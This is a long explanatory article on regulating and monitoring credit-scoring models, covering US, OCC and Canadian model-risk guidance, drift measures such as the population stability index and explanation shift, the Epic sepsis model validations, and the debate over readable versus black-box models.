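On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on managing model risk. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is also numbered SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

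It describes three ways of checking a model:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. In the loan model, a reviewer might ask why a missed payment raises the score only for applicants with high debt.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default. If 90 do, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild the model.
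- **Ongoing monitoring** evaluates whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change.

The guidance covers explanation methods under conceptual soundness. Reviewers can examine the theory behind some models' calculations, but for other models the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. SHAP is one such measure, and a reviewer could use it to check whether a boosted tree model relies on features that make financial sense. But the guidance mentions these measures only as an example, and the reviewer has to judge the model as a whole, not explain a single refusal.

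Monitoring is less optional under the guidance. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may manage the model's risk just by identifying the model and monitoring its performance and the conditions under which it could become material. More important models warrant more thorough checks. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even when a supplier withholds its code, data or method.

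The guidance also says little about records of individual decisions. It recommends documentation to help a bank continue its operations, follow up on recommendations and repair models. It has no equivalent of the AI Act's automatic logs. This reflects its definition of model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A wrong refusal may harm the applicant more than the bank, but the applicant's harm would hardly count as model risk.

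The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. For example, they would not criticise a bank just for never monitoring its credit model, but they could act if that failure led to losses or unlawful refusals of credit.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a boosted tree model that scores loan applications but not a language model that summarises them. Banks are supposed to choose controls for the excluded tools through their general risk management. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says that a bank may be unable to name the person accountable for each AI agent's ongoing performance.

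The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that the agencies planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. Neither step changes a lender's duty under Regulation B to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

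The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework for its bank examiners. The accompanying bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses a term from a recent executive order. The OCC defines super intelligence as the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, so the term is not limited to systems more capable than people.

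The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, but it is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The April guidance still supplies the principles for other models. Examiners would therefore use the framework for an agent that gathers an applicant's documents and recommends a decision, and the April guidance for an ordinary credit score.

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components into six pillars, and performance monitoring belongs to the pillar on oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may base its measures, thresholds and procedures for raising problems on how serious the consequences could be, how independently the system acts, and how quickly it changes. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This is sensible because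 an agent that handles 9,999 applications correctly can still do great damage with the next one.

The assurance pillar covers documentation and auditability, along with testing, supplier risk and internal audit. It is meant to provide evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. An auditor might ask whether an employee reviewed a recommendation before the bank acted on it, or whether the agent used only the data it was allowed to use. Records of the review and the data used help trace a decision, but SHAP values would not show whether either requirement was met.

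Elsewhere in the framework, explainability is one of the factors a bank may consider when it classifies the risk of a use, along with the harm a wrong decision could do and whether the bank could reverse it. Morrison Foerster also notes in its summary that a complex, opaque system may make an outcome harder to explain, but the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

The framework is even less binding on banks than the April guidance. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks can still use it to see what examiners may ask about.

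### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's equivalent is Guideline E-23 on model risk management, issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers models, including AI, from design and review through monitoring to retirement.

Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A supervisor who wants to understand a model needs to know how it behaves across many cases, how the institution tested it and who is responsible for it. SHAP could contribute to the explanations regulators seem to be demanding, but the main reasons a customer was refused would cover little of what the supervisor needs to know.

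### Can monitoring replace explanations?

There are good textual arguments that monitoring takes the place of case-level explanations. Article 12 connects traceability with the functioning of the system, and two of the three purposes it gives for logs are monitoring. Monitoring duties last as long as the system is in use, while information that helps explain an output is required only "where applicable". The US guidance includes monitoring in the management of even minor models but treats interpretability measures as one option among several. The weaknesses of LIME and SHAP add a practical argument, since regulators may do better to measure a model's errors than to collect explanations that could be wrong.

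On this reading, a bank that keeps good logs and monitors its model has done what traceability requires. That is a fair account of Article 12, but it does not follow that the bank can stop explaining its decisions. The rules serve different people, who need different things:

| Who needs the information | What they should get | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Reasons for their own decision | GDPR Article 15, AI Act Article 86, Regulation B |
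| Employee overseeing the system | The means to interpret and override its output | AI Act Articles 13 and 14 |
| Provider | Information on how the system performs in use | AI Act Articles 26 and 72 |
| Supervisor | Documentation, logs and incident reports | AI Act Articles 11, 21 and 73 |
| Bank's own risk managers | Results of reviews and monitoring | US guidance, which is not binding |

Monitoring can show that a model predicts defaults as accurately as it did last year, but this does not tell an applicant that the bank refused her because of someone else's missed payment. She also has no right to see the monitoring results. Refusal letters, even accurate ones, do not show a supervisor whether the people the bank approved are repaying their loans.

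The legal texts support treating explanation and monitoring as separate duties. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected and preserves other EU rules on consumer protection, so complying with the monitoring rules in Article 72 does not excuse a lender from giving an explanation that those laws require. Article 86 of the Act also creates its own right to an explanation, which would have little purpose if monitoring were enough. In the United States, non-binding guidance cannot cancel a duty set by federal statute.

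The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, justifies the law partly on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to assess whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

The duties are separate, but a bank that keeps a full decision record for every application can use those records both to monitor the model and to answer complaints. Article 12 does not clearly require such complete records for credit scoring, so a bank that designs its logs only for monitoring may be unable to meet its duty to explain. It should first work out what an employee would need to reconstruct a single refusal, then add whatever else monitoring requires.

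For some models, the rules require only monitoring and review. For example, a bank that uses a model to estimate how much capital it needs isn't making a decision about an individual, so it has no applicant to give reasons to. SHAP may still help the bank's reviewers understand the estimate, but they can choose whether to use it.

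## What does ongoing monitoring reveal, and what does it miss?

A bank monitors a credit model by comparing current figures with earlier ones, often from the period the training data came from. Some figures are available on the day of the decision, while others take months or years.

| What the bank measures | Example | When the figures arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of applicants in each income band | At once |
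| Outputs | Share of applicants refused | At once |
| Overrides by staff | Share of the model's recommendations that employees reverse | Within days |
| Differences between groups | Approval rates for men and women | At once for approvals, later for errors |
| Errors | Predicted and actual defaults | After months or years |

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between the inputs and the true outcome. A recession can cause both. More people with low incomes apply for loans, and borrowers default more often than those with the same income and debt did before. The bank can see the first change in its application forms, but it needs repayment records to see the second.

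### Measuring a change in the inputs

The usual measure in credit risk is the population stability index, which Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace to a 1994 work by Lewis. The bank sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's share with its share when developers built the model:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

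The sum covers all the bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose low-income applicants become more common and high-income ones less so:

| Income band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Index | | | | | 0.063 |

Lewis suggested taking no action when the index is below 0.10, investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and considering a new model above 0.25. A bank that followed this rule would do nothing about an index of 0.063. But if default rates are 8% for low-income borrowers, 5% for middle-income borrowers and 2% for high-income borrowers, the expected default rate among all applicants has risen from 4.1% to 4.7%, an increase of about a seventh.

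The thresholds also don't depend on how many applicants the bank has. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from an unchanged population, using ten bands of equal size. With 50 borrowers, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the samples, which would have prompted needless rebuilds. With 100 borrowers, it did so in fewer than 1%. A real change can also go undetected. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one feature had changed enough for its average index to exceed 0.25, but the index was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated samples. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites research showing that a suitable threshold falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of bands.

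Potgieter and colleagues instead propose dividing the squared difference in each band by the old share and adding the results, which gives 0.07 for the income example. The bank first decides how large a change it will tolerate in any band, such as five percentage points. A statistical test then checks whether the data show a larger change, given the number of applicants. The bank still has to choose the tolerance, but managers can discuss five percentage points more easily than an index of 0.25.

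### Refusal rates, groups and overrides

The simplest measure of a model's output is the refusal rate. If it jumps from 20% to 30% in a month, the applicants may have changed, or a program may have started reading blank debt fields as large debts.

Comparing groups takes more care because some of them are small. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises comparing a single figure with a fixed limit, as in the four-fifths rule, under which a group's approval rate should be at least 80% of another group's. Suppose a bank approves 70% of applicants in a large group but only 11 of 20 in a small one. The small group's 55% approval rate breaks the rule, but if each of the 20 had a 70% chance of approval, 11 or fewer would get a loan about 11% of the time. In a group of 2,000, an approval rate of 57% would satisfy the rule, although chance could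 hardly explain the gap. Ferrara proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify when it is too small to support a conclusion.

If employees start overriding more of a model's recommendations, the model may no longer suit the cases they see, and the bank can find this out long before any loans default. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because employees may agree with the model or may have stopped checking it. Hospitals have a similar problem with automatic alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major US health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from a model that predicts sepsis, and attributes this as much to workload and too many alerts as to the model's errors.

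### Why one explanation cannot reveal drift

In the loan example, the bank refuses everyone who has both high debt and a missed payment. Suppose 40 of every 100 such people would once have defaulted on a loan. A confusing new banking app then causes many customers who aren't short of money to miss payments. Now only 10 of every 100 such people would default, the same rate as among applicants with high debt alone.

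The bank still refuses all 100 applicants, but 90 of them would now have repaid, up from 60. The refused applicant's score and SHAP attributions stay the same, and the attributions are as accurate as before, because the model has not changed. SHAP uses the model and its inputs but not the repayment records, so it cannot detect that a missed payment no longer predicts default as well as it did.

### Average attributions as a warning signal

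SHAP is more useful for monitoring when the bank averages the attributions of many applicants. Take the applicant with no marks as the baseline. SHAP then attributes 15 points to a missed payment for anyone who also has high debt, and zero for everyone else. If the share of applicants with both marks doubles, so does the average attribution:

| | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with high debt | 30% | 30% |
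| Applicants with a missed payment | 30% | 30% |
| Applicants with both | 10% | 20% |
| Average attribution to high debt | 7.5 | 9 |
| Average attribution to a missed payment | 1.5 | 3 |
| Refused applicants | 10% | 20% |

The stability index would be zero for debt and for missed payments, because each is as common as before. The attributions change because more people have both. In this case, the bank would notice a change anyway, since its refusal rate has doubled, but the attributions help it find the cause by pointing to debt and missed payments instead of credit history.

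A higher average doesn't mean the model has become worse. If people with both marks still default often, refusing more of them is correct.

The bank also has to keep the baseline fixed. If it used each month's applicants as the baseline for that month, the average attributions would always add up to zero, because SHAP measures every score against the baseline's average. A general rise in risk scores would then not show up in the total.

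### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, developed this idea into a test. Two of the five researchers worked at SCHUFA, the credit agency in OQ's case. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate SHAP attributions for cases from the original period that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate them for new cases.
3. Train a second, simpler model to guess from the attributions alone whether a case is old or new.
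4. Measure how well it guesses on cases it hasn't seen.

The measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that the second model scores a randomly chosen new case higher than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. A clearly higher value means the attributions have changed, and the second model's coefficients show which features changed most.

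Mougan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which two features became increasingly correlated while the distribution of each stayed the same. They also tested it on a model that predicts income from US census data, gradually adding people from an ethnic group missing from the model's training data. The table shows the correlation between each method's readings and the size of the change, where 1 is perfect. The models in both columns are boosted trees.

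| Method | Artificial data | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Testing each input separately | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Training a second model on the inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Measuring the change in predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Explanation shift clearly beat both input methods on the artificial data, which Mougan and colleagues had designed to defeat tests of single inputs. On the census data, the simplest input test did just as well. Measuring the change in predictions was almost as good as explanation shift in both experiments and doesn't require SHAP values. The main advantage of explanation shift seems to be that it helps locate a change. For example, when Mougan and colleagues applied a model trained on Californians to people in Puerto Rico, place of birth was the feature whose attributions differed most.

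Monitoring SHAP values can also avoid some false alarms. If a feature changes but the model ignores it, a test of the inputs will detect the change, while the SHAP values for that feature stay at zero.

Monitoring a model's inputs, predictions and explanations cannot detect a change like the one caused by the banking app. Mougan and colleagues show that the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while all three look the same. Once the outcomes are known, a bank can train a second model on recent loans and compare its attributions with the old model's for the same applicants. This comparison revealed a changed relation in another artificial data set.

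Ferrara describes a similar test that compares groups instead of periods. It trains a second model to predict a person's group, such as their sex, from the attributions. If the second model can do this, the credit model treats the groups differently by this definition, even if their approval rates are equal. For example, the rates may be equal because one feature favours women and another favours men by the same amount. The standard is strict, because a model that uses only income would fail it wherever the two groups' incomes differ. A bank could use the result as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of discrimination.

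### Tracking the quality of explanations

Even if a model's accuracy is stable, its explanations may become less useful. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, calls the resulting backlog "Explainability Debt" and proposes seven tools to manage it. The central one takes a weekly sample of 500 decisions and rates each explanation from three measures:

quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

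Coverage is how much of the prediction the eight largest SHAP attributions account for. Agreement compares the feature rankings from SHAP and LIME, and stability compares explanations of similar decisions from one week to the next. The debt score is the share of decisions whose quality falls below a set limit, normally 0.75.

Pathak tested the proposal on one fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day. Over twelve months, the system's accuracy stayed at about 98%, while the debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The stability index for the number of transactions per account reached 0.28. Pathak attributes two thirds of the debt score's rise to this group of features. By the end of the year, the system also failed a separate daily check on transactions above $10,000.

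The forecasting results are less convincing. Pathak reports that the debt score grew by 0.008 a week and that this trend predicted a breach of the 0.25 limit six months ahead. But the score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 over a year, which is only about 0.0024 a week. At 0.008 a week, it would have reached about 0.52. The score at the supposed breach was 0.23, which is below the limit.

Other parts of TRACE remain proposals. Pathak describes a monthly check of whether experts accept the explanations, but gives no results. Pathak also presents a debt score below 0.05 as the mark of a well-run system, but the system never reached that target. It did restrict some decisions after an alert, and the score fell from 0.20 to 0.19 before rising again.

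The definition of quality is also flawed. LIME and SHAP can disagree when both are right, as they do on the refused loan. Coverage falls when a model spreads its reliance over many features, even if SHAP describes this exactly. A rising debt score is therefore a reason to look at some explanations, but it doesn't show that they have become less faithful. Pathak presents TRACE as a way to comply with transparency duties in the EU AI Act and gives their start date as August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

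### A failure that outcomes exposed

Hospitals often learn the true outcome within days, so they can check a model much sooner than a lender can. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage the organs. Epic Systems, a hospital software company, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

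| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 (67%) |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 12% |
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| AUC in the validation | 0.63 |

The AUC is the chance that the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why the two figures differ. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores calculated after a clinician had acted. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

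An explanation of a single score might have provided a clue, since the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. But it could not have shown that the model missed two thirds of the cases. The model was a logistic regression, so anyone with its coefficients could have explained every score exactly without learning how many cases it missed.

The Michigan study was a one-off check, and the weakness it found was present from the start rather than caused by drift. Drift may have come later. In April 2020, the university paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, COVID-19 may have changed the mix of patients so much that the model performed worse, though even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources.

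Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. But when the alert threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

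To catch 60% of cases, one hospital needed an alert threshold of 14 points out of 100 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Measured performance also depends on the unit of evaluation. At Emory Healthcare, the AUC was 0.90 for whole visits but 0.76 for individual scores.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

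If a bank defines default as three missed instalments within a year, it must wait a year to fully judge this month's decisions. Until then, it can monitor the model's inputs and outputs, or early signs such as a missed first instalment. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) noted in an earlier version of *Explanation Shift* that only a few applications supply the outcomes needed for direct monitoring. Without outcomes, nobody can reliably estimate how much a model's accuracy has fallen unless they can rule out some kinds of change.

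Refused applicants are harder to monitor because they never get a loan to repay. Outcome monitoring can therefore reveal loans that the bank should have refused, but not applicants it should have approved. In the banking app example, 90 of every 100 people refused for high debt and a missed payment would have repaid, but none of them appears in the bank's default records. If people with high debt but no missed payment began to default more often, the bank would find out, because it lends to them.

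The bank could find wrongful refusals by lending to a small random sample of the people its model rejects. Suppose it lends to 50 of them and expects 40% to default. If only five default instead of about 20, the bank has good evidence that the model is too strict. These loans will cost the bank money if the model is right, and some borrowers will end up with debts they can't repay. The bank could instead ask a credit agency how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but the people who found another lender may be better risks than the rest.

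A model's output can also influence the outcomes that the monitor later uses. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert may prompt a clinician to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of their study's definition of sepsis. This could make the model look more accurate than it is, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version came into use. A lender may face a similar problem if it charges high-risk customers more interest, because the higher payments can cause defaults.

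### One applicant among thousands

Whoever monitors the model has to decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. If a bank tests 100 features every month and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it can expect about one false alarm a month even when nothing has changed. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real changes go undetected.

No threshold will catch every individual error. Suppose 10,000 people apply in a month and the bank refuses 2,000 of them. If it refuses one more because a credit agency added someone else's missed payment to her file, the refusal rate rises from 20% to 20.01%. The average attributions and the stability index barely move, and she will never appear in the default records because she never received a loan. Even if the bank noticed the rise in refusals, she could not learn from it why the bank had refused her.

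## Would a model simple enough to read solve the problem?

If the bank's model were simple enough to read, an employee could tell her exactly how it calculated her score, without LIME or SHAP. People call such models inherently interpretable, because anyone can follow the calculation from the inputs to the output. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use them for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to complex models.

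### The case for readable models

Rudin argues that if a separate explanation matched the complex model in every case, it could replace the model, and that otherwise it is wrong about some people. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants misdescribes the model's decisions for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly from the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race.

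These objections apply most directly to LIME, which imitates the model. Exact SHAP values are correct averages of the model's outputs, but they leave out most of what the model does. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Complexity also leads to mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 5% for a form with five inputs. And a judge who can't see the formula may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and so may not allow for it.

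Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as complex ones when the data are tables with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted new arrests within two years about as well as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. This comparison doesn't show that three rules can match a boosted tree model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if its owner published it.

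Rudin's more general reason is that many different models often fit the same data equally well. This makes the reasons for a refusal somewhat arbitrary, but she argues that a larger number of accurate models also makes it more likely that at least one of them is simple. She presents this as a theory, so only measurements can show whether it holds for lending.

### Reading a refusal off a scorecard

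Most scorecards are logistic regressions. The developer first divides each feature into bands and gives each band a value called its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(share of good borrowers in the band ÷ share of defaulters in the band)

Suppose 10% of a bank's good borrowers had missed a payment, compared with 40% of its defaulters. The weight of evidence is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.40) = −1.39 for a missed payment and ln(0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 0.41 for none. The regression then finds one coefficient for each feature, adds up the products, and converts the sum z into a probability of default:

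probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

If the coefficient for missed payments is −0.8, a missed payment adds 1.11 to z and a clean record subtracts 0.32. The difference of 1.43 multiplies the odds of default by about four, whatever the applicant's other features. Lenders usually convert these figures into whole points.

This kind of scorecard can't represent a joint effect, such as a missed payment that matters only for people with high debt, unless the developer adds a feature for it. An explainable boosting machine can find such effects itself. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, give its formula:

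z = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fⱼₖ is a table of values for a pair of features. To train the curves, the software fits a small tree using one feature, calculates the remaining errors, and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through the features, sometimes for 10,000 rounds, and each tree changes the prediction only slightly. The curve for a feature is the sum of its trees. The software can train the tables for pairs in a similar way.

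An employee can look up each of an applicant's values on the curves and add the results. In this invented example, the bank refuses anyone with a probability of default above 20%.

| Term | Refused applicant | Same applicant without the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Debt of 12,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Credit history of one year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 | −0.1 |
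| Debt and missed payments together | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Sum (z) | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| Probability of default | 27% | 9% |

The left column shows the model's own calculation, so it cannot misrepresent the model. The right column shows that the bank would have approved the applicant if not for the missed payment.

The loan formula used throughout, 10 + 20D + 10H + 30DM, is a model of the same type, with one pair. But even this exact formula doesn't determine how much of the score to credit to debt and how much to the missed payment, because there is more than one way to write it:

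10 + 20D + 10H + 30DM = 2.5 + 35D + 10H + 15M + 30(D − ½)(M − ½)

The left and right versions give every applicant the same score. A missed payment has no points of its own on the left and 15 on the right. If each mark applies to half of the customers, independently of the others, software that fits the single features first and the pairs afterwards will produce the right-hand version. A bank that has to list its main reasons in order must still either choose between the two versions or name the combination of high debt and a missed payment as one reason.

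### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Researchers usually compare credit models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used credit card data from Taiwan and a survey of who has a bank account in four East African countries. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025) predicted bond defaults.

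| Data | Logistic regression | Complex model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| East African bank accounts | 0.854 | 0.873 (XGBoost) | 0.019 |
| Average of 14 loan data sets | 0.715 | 0.764 (TabPFN-3) | 0.049 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | 0.775 (XGBoost) | 0.056 |
| Southern European lender | 0.734 | 0.792 (neural network) | 0.058 |
| Bonds | 0.637 | 0.992 (random forest) | 0.355 |

For the Southern European lender, the neural network would correctly rank about six more out of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower than the simpler model would. Giving up that accuracy would be a real loss, although the financial cost depends on loan sizes and where the lender sets its limit. The bond data are an outlier, and a single decision tree, which people can read if it is small, scored 0.937 on them.

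The gap also depends on the data. When Baesens and colleagues trained models on only 750 past loans, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.673 and CatBoost, their best boosted tree model, had 0.677. When they removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers defaulted, logistic regression did slightly better than CatBoost. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best in both cases. It is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial tables, and it uses the bank's past loans as input whenever it makes a prediction. However, it underestimated the default rate in all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression had almost no such bias overall.

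Logistic regression isn't the best readable model available, so these gaps probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Schwartz and colleagues tested explainable boosting machines on data from Lending Club, an American online lender. They trained XGBoost on all the features and used SHAP to find the ten most important. Readable models trained on these ten performed comparably to XGBoost with the full set. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. In a 2018 competition on credit data from the scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well as black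 boxes, and an additive model her team entered won one of the prizes.

But matching XGBoost may not be enough. In Baesens and colleagues' comparison, XGBoost scored 0.725 on average, closer to logistic regression's score than to CatBoost's 0.750. They did not test any boosted additive models, so the gap between those and the best current methods on loan data is unclear.

Comparing models on a fixed data set also misses one advantage of readable models, which is that they help people find and correct mistakes in the data. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the models and correcting the mistakes they found in the data.

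Finance professionals seem unwilling to trade much accuracy for readability. The 20 interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view that such a trade would be wrong in medicine, because doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if nobody can read it.

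Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend for lending, because it requires lenders to measure the difference in accuracy without assuming that it is zero.

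### Combining a scorecard with a complex model

Kanziga and colleagues tried to keep most of the accuracy by adding a boosted correction to a scorecard. On the Taiwanese data, this hybrid scored 0.776, about the same as XGBoost. They measured how readable each prediction was:

readable share = scorecard's probability ÷ (scorecard's probability + size of the correction)

If the scorecard gives 0.30 and the correction adds 0.20, the readable share is 0.6. Kanziga and colleagues call a prediction fully interpretable when this share is 0.9 or above, and only about 6% of predictions reached that level in each data set. When the share is below 0.7, they consider the scorecard an insufficient explanation and use SHAP to explain the correction.

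In East Africa, the rate of falling into this least readable group was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with at most a primary education than for those with more schooling. A lender using such a model could give its worst explanations to people who already have the least access to banks. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference may come from the measure itself, because the readable share tends to be high when the scorecard's probability is high.

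### When a readable model is hard to read

A sum of curves is easy to follow with ten features but not with 200 features and dozens of pairs. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) considers additive models highly interpretable only if they are "adequately simple". Rudin's answer is to limit the size during training. Her team's method for finding short lists of rules, for example, minimises

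share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the method adds a rule only if that rule reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Finding the best short model can take a lot of computing and expert time, which Rudin thinks is worth spending on important decisions.

Even a small model may need some explanation. *No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Suppose a decision tree refuses a loan applicant after testing for a short credit history, then for high debt, then for a missed payment. The applicant's path includes all three, and someone has to compare the branches to find out that the short history made no difference to the refusal.

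Correlated features cause another problem, which statisticians call concurvity. At a bank where high debt (D) and missed payments (M) always occur together, the formulas 10 + 60D, 10 + 60M and 10 + 30D + 30M all fit the data equally well. An explainable boosting machine would end up near the last one, because it takes small steps and alternates between the features. The employee can still see exactly how the model calculated the score. But the curves don't show whether debt or missed payments cause default, and the bank might get different curves after retraining on slightly different data. Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommend checking for correlations and asking experts to review the selected features.

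A list of points for each word of a text or pixel of an image would make little sense. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head. These are about as accurate as the networks they came from. Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that Rudin's advice assumes organisations can choose between models, which they no longer can where they depend on large language models. This objection doesn't weaken the case for scorecards in ordinary lending, where the inputs are mostly numbers and categories.

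### What remains to be traced

With a readable model, an auditor can see exactly how the inputs produced the score. The decision record is also easier to keep, because the bank can store the whole formula with each application and an auditor can repeat the calculation years later. The bank still has to record the applicant's data, the limit that applied that day, and what its employees did with the score.

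People also can't tell from the formula that a missed payment belongs to someone else. But with only ten features, the bank could send the applicant every value and the points assigned to it, and she could check them all. Bank employees may be less likely to spot errors. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, data scientists missed most of the planted problems, even though about half of the participants had plots from an additive model.

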